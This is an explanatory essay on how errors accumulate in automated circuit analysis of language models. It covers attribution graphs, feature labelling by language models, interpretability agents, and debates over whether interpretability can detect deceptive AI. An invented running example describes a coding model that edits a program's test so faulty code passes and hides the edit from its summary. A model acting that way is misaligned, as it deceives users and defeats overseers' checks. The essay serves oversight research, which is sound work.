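# How errors combine in automated circuit analysis of language models

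## How a circuit analysis is made, and which steps are now automated

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A circuit is the part of the network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A circuit analysis usually starts from a single output token and works backwards to the internal activity that produced it. The result is a few sentences or a diagram explaining what the model did.

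In 2025 people did nearly all of the interpreting in circuit analysis. By late 2026 AI systems can name the parts of a circuit, group them, write an account of what the circuit does, and run experiments to test that account. Every step from the model to the account is inexact, whether a person or a machine does it. Researchers disagree about how the errors combine, and in particular about whether the final account is less reliable than the separate steps would suggest. This matters most for accounts of a model's goals, because a judgement about the model's safety might rest on them.

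One short prompt illustrates the whole procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin during training. The output would be the same either way, so telling which happened requires examining the model's internal computation.

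### From neurons to features

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first converts each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a shared memory for all the layers.

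Attention layers move information between positions in the text. One part of the attention computation determines which earlier positions to draw on, and another determines what to copy from them. This is how information from "Dallas" can reach the final word "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The other layers are MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on each position separately using many small units called neurons. The values of all these units for a given text are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and here "Austin" scores highest.

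Listing the neurons that were active rarely helps explain the answer, because neurons are typically polysemantic. A neuron that is active on "Dallas" may also be active on several things unrelated to cities. Researchers think superposition is part of the cause. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, a learned set of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers use it to describe the model's internal activity in more readable units. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and that researchers treat as representing one concept, such as Texas. Sparse autoencoders, the older kind of dictionary, take in the activations at one place in the model and output an approximation of them. A transcoder takes in the input to an MLP layer and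 approximates the layer's output, so it replaces a computation. This makes circuits easier to trace. A neuron passes its input through a nonlinear function, after which there is no clean way to divide a later effect among its earlier causes. Transcoder features stand in for the whole MLP computation, including the nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on the next can be calculated by multiplication and addition.

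Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the Dallas analysis, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ. The feature activations at that layer are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) ),

where E(ℓ) is a learned encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The approximation of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

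ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ),

with a learned decoder matrix D for each pair of layers. Training pushes down two quantities together: the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, and a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. These pull against each other, since more active features give a closer copy but a less readable one.

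Software did the training in 2025 and still does, but people choose the size of the dictionary and the weight of the penalty. For Haiku, the largest dictionary held 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because graphs at that level had looked interpretable in early trials in their graph viewer. A preference for readable graphs therefore shapes the features before anyone traces a circuit.

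### A copy of the model for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers replaced by transcoder features and its attention layers left in place. It is an imperfect copy, and the error from each layer carries into the next. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model gave the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adapt the copy to that prompt. They run the original model on it and record the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each other position) and the factors by which the model normalises its activity. The adapted copy, called the local replacement model, uses these values as constants. They then add back, at every layer and position, whatever the features did not reconstruct.

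After these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features reach the answer in the way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a more complicated function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Measuring this requires disturbing both models and comparing what changes.

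The corrections also limit what the analysis can explain. With attention frozen, it shows what information travelled from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. The remainders that the researchers added back appear as error nodes, which feed into later features but have no traceable causes of their own, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

### The attribution graph

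Software next computes an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. Its edges give the linear effect of each node on later ones. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s→t) sums up all the linear routes from the source's output to the target's input, whether they run straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. A strong connection from a barely active feature thus gives a small edge. And because every nonlinearity between the features is now a constant, the total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges:

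h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + …

If the sum exceeds the feature's threshold, it is also the feature's activation.

An invented graph illustrates the arithmetic. Its five nodes are a "Dallas" feature with activation 4, a "capital" feature with activation 5, an error node, a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin".

| Edge | Source activation *a* | Virtual weight *w* | Edge weight *A* | Share of total edge score |
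|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 30% |
| error node → Texas | – | – | 0.4 | 6% |
| capital → Texas | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.5% (pruned) |
| Texas → Austin | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 37.5% |
| capital → Austin | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 18.75% |
| Dallas → Austin | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 6.25% |

The input to "Texas" is 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 2.5, and this value is used to calculate its outgoing edge. The score for "Austin" is 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.0, of which 3.0 comes through "Texas" and 0.5 comes through a shortcut directly from "Dallas". The real graph for Haiku also contained both a two-step path and a shortcut.

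The last column of the table covers pruning, which removes the nodes and edges with the least estimated influence so that people can read the graph. Even for a short prompt, an unpruned graph can have millions of edges. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "Austin", so its influence is 0.6. "Dallas" supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" directly and 80% of the input to "Texas", so its influence is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. If N is the matrix of rescaled edge weights, the sum over paths of every length is N + N² + N³ + …, which equals (I − N)⁻¹ − I and can be computed in a single calculation.

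An edge's score is its share of the target's input times the target's influence. For capital → Texas that is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 1.5% of the total of 1.6. By default the algorithm keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. The node step makes little sense with five nodes. The edge step removes only capital → Texas, since the other five edges make up 98.5% of the total. In the pruned graph, the inputs to the Texas feature add up to 2.4, although its activation is 2.5.

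In real graphs, the default settings cut the number of nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly five-hundredfold, but often still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds arbitrarily. The graph also shows only active features, so if the model gave its answer partly because a feature was inactive, that feature has no node unless a researcher adds one.

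Software has done the tracing and pruning from the start. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* released code for generating graphs, with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models. Users still had to annotate the graphs themselves. Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) counted over 7,000 graphs generated on the site in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report from five organisations. They also found the Dallas circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model from Google. "Texas" features come first, followed by "say Austin" features, with shortcuts alongside. They point out that a graph of this kind is an execution trace, which records how the model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt but does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals.

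### Labels, supernodes and the written account

At this point the features in the graph have numbers but no labels. A feature label is a short description in ordinary language of what a feature responds to or does. To write one, a researcher reads passages on which the feature is active, checks which output tokens it promotes and looks at its neighbours in the graph. Features close to the input are easy to label because they tend to be active on particular words. Features close to the output are also easy because they promote particular words, and they get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

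In 2025, people wrote the feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found their own more reliable. Their own could also be wrong. In a study of addition, they were able to check each feature against every possible sum of two numbers below 100, and found that a feature they had labelled "a sum ending in 5" was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The sample texts fitted both labels.

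Many features in a graph do nearly the same job, so the analyst next gathers them into supernodes and treats each one as playing a single role. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes including "capital", "say a capital", "Texas" and "say Austin". The right grouping depends on the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, they put three features for the word "digital" into one group. The features responded to different spellings and contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym. The team tried several clustering methods and reported that none could cover the range of groupings they needed.

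In 2026, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) automated every step from tracing to written descriptions of the groups, though the researchers still set the number of groups by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, August 2026) describes a simpler pipeline. For each feature in a pruned Gemma-2-2B graph, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a label based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The same model then uses the labels to form supernodes from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge duplicates and drop irrelevant groups. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features this way costs about five cents, while full annotation by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

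Patel and colleagues compared the machine's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and ten feature labels and had to pick the one label that belonged to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 80.8% for machine groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups. In a second test, which used passages of text instead of labels, human and machine groups both scored about 82%. Both tests favor groups whose members have similar labels. Human analysts also group features that look different but act on the same later nodes, which may lower their scores on tests like these.

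A more relevant test used 100 prompts of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the middle step in 97. In two of the failures, the graph contained the relevant feature but the pipeline left it ungrouped; in the third, the pruned graph had no such feature. The test is lenient, though, because GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and can, for example, predict a Texas group from the mention of Dallas. Changing the activity of the groups inside Gemma gave independent support. Suppressing the middle step lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling its activity raised it. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. Patel and colleagues also note that their pipeline groups features without using their layers, their positions or any of the edges between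 them.

The same team tried automating part of the choice of what to study. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a larger model rate how interesting each one was. They then read the top ten themselves and found two that seemed worth reporting.

Once the groups are labelled, writing the account takes little further work. For Haiku, the account is roughly that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin", while a weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as distilled and subjectively chosen simplifications of graphs that themselves simplify the model. In 2025 people decided what to leave out, whereas in the pipeline of Arora and colleagues a language model condenses the descriptions of each group.

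### Testing the account on the original model

Everything so far describes the local replacement model, so the account is still a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Researchers test it with an intervention, in which they change an internal activation in the original model and observe the effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and supernodes before they measured any results. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, the "say a capital" group changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

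The researchers then took the features for California from a parallel prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the features for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, there would be no reason to expect this answer, so the result is the best single piece of evidence that the state is an intermediate step in this computation.

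Some confirmations are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their intervention method almost forces the direct effect of one feature on the next to agree with the graph. The informative effects are those further downstream, especially on the output.

In 2025, people designed these tests and software ran them. Interpretability agents, AI systems that choose and run interpretability experiments and write up the explanation, can now do both. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one built on Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes three to five hypotheses about each component of a known circuit in turn, picks the next experiments and writes the final description. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does a little more, writing its own analysis code and describing the whole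 task at the end.

### Where errors can enter

| Step | Who did it in 2025 | Late 2026 | Kind of error that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompt | People | A language model can shortlist graphs for people to review | The case is untypical of the model's behaviour |
| Training the sparse dictionary | Software; people chose size and sparsity | Unchanged | Some concepts have no feature, or a feature is broader or narrower than the concept |
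| Building the replacement model | Software | Unchanged | The features reach the same output by different steps from the original |
| Fitting it to one prompt | Software | Unchanged | The causes of the attention patterns drop out; error nodes hide whatever produced them |
| Computing the edges | Software | Unchanged | Silent features are missing; an edge holds for this prompt and not for others |
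| Pruning | Software; people set the thresholds | Unchanged | Contributions that are small singly but matter together disappear |
| Labelling features | People, sometimes from machine drafts | Language models | The label is too broad, too narrow or wrong |
| Grouping into supernodes | People | Language models or clustering | Features with different roles share a group, or a relevant one has none |
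| Writing the account | People | Language models and agents | The account claims more than the graph supports, or omits a parallel path |
| Intervening on the model | People designed the tests; software ran them | Agents can design and run them | The output changes for a reason other than the one in the account, or the test is one that a wrong account would also pass |

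## Four views on how far the final account can be trusted

Researchers who work with attribution graphs broadly agree that an untested graph is only a hypothesis. They disagree about how much can go wrong between the graph and the written account, and about whether testing can correct it. The four positions below overlap, and Ameisen and colleagues give arguments for three of them.

An invented case makes the four views easier to compare. A user asks a coding model to repair a program. The model instead edits the program's test so that the faulty code passes, and leaves the edit out of its summary. An interpretability agent traces the output and reports that the model was aiming for a passing score and concealed the edit because it expected the user to object. A developer might delay a release because of this claim about the model's goals, but might have gone ahead if the agent had reported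 an innocent oversight.

### Errors accumulate

The agent's report is true only if several conditions all hold. The dictionary has to contain a feature that represents the user's likely objection, and the label has to describe that feature correctly. The replacement model has to use the feature as the original model does. Pruning must not have removed a competing path, such as one through features for keeping summaries short. The pattern also has to recur on other prompts, because a pattern in a single output would hardly count as a goal. The report cannot be more probable than the least probable of these conditions, and it is usually less probable.

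Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but its premises have been published, mostly by people who build the graphs. One premise is that errors in the replacement model carry from layer to layer, so later features receive inputs unlike those in training. Adding back the errors for one prompt hides this problem but doesn't fix it. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two diverged more with each layer.

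Another premise concerns feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues say theirs are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when the features are active. Given their mistakes with addition, they ask how much worse the problem must be with "dozens of gradations of refusal features". A feature for "the user would object" is more like a refusal feature than an addition feature, since nobody can list all the cases in which it should be active.

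Automation adds steps through which an error can pass. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, a language model groups features into supernodes based on their labels, so a wrong label can affect the group and then the account without anyone looking at the feature again. In the Dallas example, readers would at least notice an absurd account because they know which state Dallas is in, but they have no comparable knowledge of what a coding model is aiming for.

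On this view, the final account may be untrustworthy even if no single step is bad. Neel Nanda, who heads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published the sceptical post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in 2025. One commenter wrote that they would not know what might emerge from "combining many things that individually make sense" even if researchers understood 99.9% of a model.

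### Experiments can remove the wrong accounts

A defender of testing can accept that argument's premises and still reject its conclusion. On this view, the steps that produce an account determine how good a guess it is, but whether to believe it depends on the results of testing it.

Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as hypotheses "which must be validated with perturbation experiments" on the original model. If the agent is right about the coding model, suppressing the features for the user's objection should make the model more likely to mention the edit in its summary. The result of this experiment does not depend on how carefully anyone labelled the features.

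Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, connect this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Where a hypothesis came from has no bearing on whether it is justified, so it has to be justified separately. Although they criticize much current practice, they grant that these experiments provide real evidence, because a replacement model that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

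The case for testing accounts depends heavily on how often a wrong one would pass. Suppose an automated pipeline produces 100 accounts, of which only 40 are right, and that right accounts pass the test 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. Then 36 right accounts and 6 wrong ones pass, so 86% of the accounts that pass are right, compared with 40% before testing. If wrong accounts pass half the time, 30 of them pass and the figure falls from 86% to 55%.

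A well-chosen experiment can keep that rate down, because a graph predicts more than the final answer. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one starting from the words about sport and the other from the name. If the paths are parallel, suppressing either should damage the answer but leave the other path mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues found roughly this pattern. A graph that placed one path after the other would have predicted a different result.

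Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that their experiments go as far as this view needs. They usually change a whole supernode at once, look only at the direction of the effects, and report the layer at which the effect was largest. They acknowledge that their graphs make much finer predictions than these tests can check. The claim that enough experiments would clean up the output of an automated pipeline is an extrapolation from their position. Šekrst and Geld object that testing by intervention is valid in theory but does not scale, because each prompt takes so much human work. Agents that design and run the experiments could take over much of that work, which makes the extrapolation more plausible than it was in 2025.

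In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He thinks such a scan is needed because behaviour is poor evidence of deceit. He expects models to contain millions of circuits and says Anthropic is working on ways to find them automatically. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He bases his confidence on the pace of recent progress, but he worries that powerful AI might arrive first.

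### The foundations may be wrong

Some critics think that circuit analysis has systematic errors that repeating the analysis would not remove. If the features, the replacement model or the score used to choose between circuits is systematically wrong, better labelling and more careful writing will not help, and adding up the errors at each step will miss the main one. Three papers make parts of this case, but none makes all of it.

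The first view, from Paulo and Belrose (2025), is that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, and that researchers should not read it as a universal list of the features the model truly uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they found that the features depended substantially on the random numbers with which training began. In their view, researchers are looking for useful ways to divide the activity into categories, which they can then divide further. Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model would never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope seems to presuppose a single correct way to divide a model's activity into features.

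For the coding model, this would mean that "the user would object" is one of several workable categories for the same activity. An agent could label and trace the feature perfectly and still write an account in terms of a category that the model does not use. This finding may not carry over to the Haiku graphs, which use a cross-layer transcoder, because Paulo and Belrose studied sparse autoencoders. A category can also support true predictions even if other categories would have served as well.

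Šekrst and Geld argue that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model, and explains the original model only to the extent that the replacement is faithful to it. They compare this to the use of model organisms in biology, where researchers study a convenient animal and draw conclusions about another by assuming that the two are similar. Matching outputs cannot establish that the replacement and original models are similar. Ameisen and colleagues concede much of this, and note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's.

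They also give an example of how the substitute could mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two groups reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated features into features at the first layer, which makes its graph much easier to read but hides the mutual reinforcement. If the original model does work by mutual reinforcement, the more readable graph is less faithful, and interpreting it better would not recover the missing information.

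Šekrst and Geld say that interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. The output comes from the original model, but the features that the experimenter changes still come from the transcoder.

Most of their paper is about a newer method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a short English description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that this checks whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone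 replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

The researchers who built the method advise users to treat its descriptions as hypotheses and to confirm them in other ways. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for claims about ordinary behaviour, where people need it least. Researchers can confirm those claims by intervening on the model or inspecting its training data. For hidden objectives, the right answer is known only in models where researchers planted the objective, so there is no known answer to check against for a model in normal use. An experiment on the coding model could show that some internal state affects whether it mentions the edit. It would not establish that the state is an expectation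 that the user will object, because a representation of the task instructions might respond in the same way.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the scoring rule used to choose circuits. Automated methods usually pick the circuit with the best circuit faithfulness, a measure of how well a circuit alone preserves the model's output when researchers replace everything outside it. Geng and colleagues argue that improving the search, which researchers have tended to treat as the remaining difficulty, helps only if better circuits receive better scores.

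They are doubtful because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement signals, even though another circuit is closer to what the model does in normal use. In their experiments, the score was sometimes higher for a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well than another of the same size. These were circuits for whole tasks, mostly made up of connections between model components, and not attribution graphs for single prompts. The argument still matters for automation, because an agent that optimises harder for a flawed score may only get better at finding the wrong circuit.

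### Useful evidence that falls short of verification

Nanda expects neither interpretability nor judging a model by its behaviour to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major change in research methods. He says he used to accept the argument that researchers should look inside a model because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, whereas faking its internal activity seems much harder. He now thinks this argument accounts for the flaws in judging a model by its behaviour but not for equally serious flaws in interpretability. The best interpretability tools have inherent errors, and superposition makes concepts hard to separate. He wrote the post partly in response to Amodei's essay, but later added that the essay does not explicitly say interpretability is the only reliable path, which was the strongest claim he had set out to refute.

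He nonetheless thinks that interpretability is worth investing in as part of a portfolio that includes reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and setting traps in which a deceptive model might reveal itself. An imperfect method is valuable if it fails in different cases from the rest. If two methods each miss a fifth of deceptive models and their misses are unrelated, only one such model in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same models, the second method adds nothing. On this view, the agent's report is valuable if it carries information that the other checks lack, which it could do even after losing a good deal of accuracy.

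This view gives more weight to positive findings than to negative ones. A report that the coding model hid its edit on purpose gives investigators something to follow up by other means. A report that found no concealment is much weaker evidence because, as Nanda asks, how would anyone know they hadn't just missed it? One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might contain a deceptive circuit. Another replied that existing explanations cover something like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they address.

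One other reader, who works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive, and so thought the research a worse investment. Another observed that a safe model and a dangerous one may behave identically in every test, and that looking inside is then necessary to tell them apart. Both points are compatible with Nanda's position, since a method can be necessary and still be unreliable.

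He took the same position in later statements. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple detectors that researchers train on a model's activations, and that safety needed "a portfolio of different things". The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised his view of the most ambitious form of the field as "probably dead". That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would now choose problems connected to concrete safety goals and judge its methods by their performance on measurable tasks. He cited a case at Anthropic in which adding a direction to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

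Automation can weaken the portfolio argument. If the same language model writes the account of a circuit and reads the chain of thought for signs of deceit, the two checks may well fail together, and the account would then add less than it appears to.

### Where the views part

Seven questions separate these positions, and evidence bears on each of them.

1. How do errors at separate steps combine? The accumulation argument assumes that an account needs every step to be right. If several paths or tests support the same conclusion, a mistake in one may do little harm.

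2. Are the learned features stable enough to build on? If another training run would have produced different features, an account may depend on an accident of training. It might also survive the change, if different features lead to the same conclusion.

3. How accurate are machine-written feature labels? Agents often work from labels, so errors here could pass into everything that follows. Defenders of testing would expect experiments to catch the errors that matter.

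4. How much of the model's computation does an attribution graph capture? What a graph leaves out might be background detail, or it might be the part that would change the explanation.

5. Do interpretability agents correct earlier errors or add to them? An agent could return to a doubtful feature and test it again. It could also turn a doubtful label into a confident sentence.

6. Can interventions on the model expose accumulated error? The case for testing needs wrong accounts to fail often. Critics of the foundations expect some wrong accounts to pass because the tests use the same features, or because the scoring rule favours them.

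7. Can graphs of single prompts support claims about a model's goals? Amodei's hope requires that methods like these eventually reveal tendencies that hold across many situations. For Nanda's portfolio it would be enough if they sometimes gave investigators a lead that they could not have found from behaviour.

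## How errors at separate steps combine

If each of five steps in an analysis is right 90% of the time, all five could be right in anywhere from 50% to 90% of analyses, depending on how often the mistakes occur in the same analyses. That overlap can't be worked out from the error rates of the separate steps. A conclusion can also be right even when one of the steps behind it is wrong. Error rates alone are therefore not enough to support the accumulation argument.

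### The product rule and its bounds

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's report on the coding model depends on five steps, from finding the right feature to writing the account, and that each is right 90% of the time. The steps are independent if a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five are right is then the product of the separate chances:

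0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If each of ten steps has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this multiplication rule for step-by-step reasoning by language models. The proof assumes that the steps fail independently and that the answer is right if and only if every step is right.

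The rule also means that very long chains can succeed if each step is reliable enough. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to some level s. This number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the reliability of one step. For an even chance, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the task was a disk-moving puzzle, and the error rate per step stayed almost constant as the number of disks grew. The researchers could estimate that rate from a random sample of steps because they knew the right move at every step. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for a circuit analysis of an ordinary model.

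Without independence, the step rates give only an upper and a lower bound. In 100 analyses with five steps at 90%, each step goes wrong 10 times, which makes 50 mistakes in total. If no analysis contains more than one mistake, they spoil 50 analyses and leave 50 that are right throughout. They cannot spoil more than that, so the lower bound is 50%. At the other extreme, all the mistakes fall in the same 10 analyses and the other 90 are right throughout. The figure cannot be higher, because an analysis with every step right also has its first step right, and only 90 do. In general, if e₁ to eₙ are the error rates of the steps,

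1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ≤ chance that all are right ≤ 1 − (the largest e).

If each of ten steps is correct 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are correct can be anywhere from zero to 90%, so we can infer very little about a long pipeline from the step rates alone.

### A shared cause

Errors in one pipeline often have a common cause. The label, the group and the written account may all be wrong if the dictionary has no feature for the user's objection. The same can happen if one language model does all the later steps and misinterprets the prompt.

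Suppose, again with invented figures, that 8% of analyses contain a single flaw that spoils every step, and that in the other 92% the steps fail independently. Each step is still right 90% of the time overall if its reliability in the unspoiled analyses is 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978. The chance that all five are right is then

0.92 × 0.978⁵ ≈ 0.82,

compared with 0.59 under independence. No step has become more reliable. There are as many mistakes as before, but they fall in fewer analyses.

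Clustering has the opposite effect on repeated checks, making them less reliable. Suppose three reviewers judge the same claim, each is right 90% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.97. If the shared flaw misleads all three in 8% of cases, and each is still right 90% of the time overall, the probability falls to 0.92 × (0.978³ + 3 × 0.978² × 0.022) ≈ 0.92. The table extends the example to other sizes of the shared flaw, with every step and every reviewer still right 90% of the time. An error correlation of 0 means that two steps go wrong together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always go wrong together.

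| Chance of the shared flaw | Error correlation | All five steps right | Majority of three reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 59% | 97% |
| 4% | 0.38 | 70% | 95% |
| 8% | 0.78 | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 1 | 90% | 90% |

Correlation between errors therefore makes it more likely that every step in a chain is right, but it makes repeated checks less useful because they tend to fail together. For example, an account that reappears at several pruning thresholds has passed tests that all use the same features, so a flaw in those features could affect every test. The errors that remain in a correlated chain are also harder to notice. With the 8% flaw, nearly half of the faulty analyses are wrong at every step, and their labels, groups and conclusions may fit together well.

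*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the reliability of agents falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors at different steps. Correlation can't explain the faster fall if the error rate per step stays fixed. The paper's formula makes the chance of failure grow exponentially with the number of steps, but that chance can never exceed the sum of the step error rates, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. More likely, the error rate rises during the run. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than independent errors would predict. The drop typically came at lengths of 10 to 300, far too short to fill the model's context window.

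### When one mistake leads to another

One reason for a rising error rate would be that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. How much this matters depends on what the analysis needs. The chance that every step is right always equals

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given that step 1 was right) × …

Suppose an agent labels a feature correctly 90% of the time, and groups it correctly 90% of the time if the label is right but only 50% of the time if the label is wrong. Both steps are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The 50% doesn't affect this figure because it applies only when the label is wrong. It does affect how often the agent recovers from a wrong label, and it lowers the overall success rate for grouping to 86%. Multiplying the two overall rates, 0.9 × 0.86, gives 77%, which underestimates how often both steps are right.

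Sinha and colleagues tested whether models react to their own mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

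The researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, which let them separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a long conversation. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when this share was larger. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. However, Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An interpretability agent is less able to ignore its earlier work because it needs the labels to write the account.

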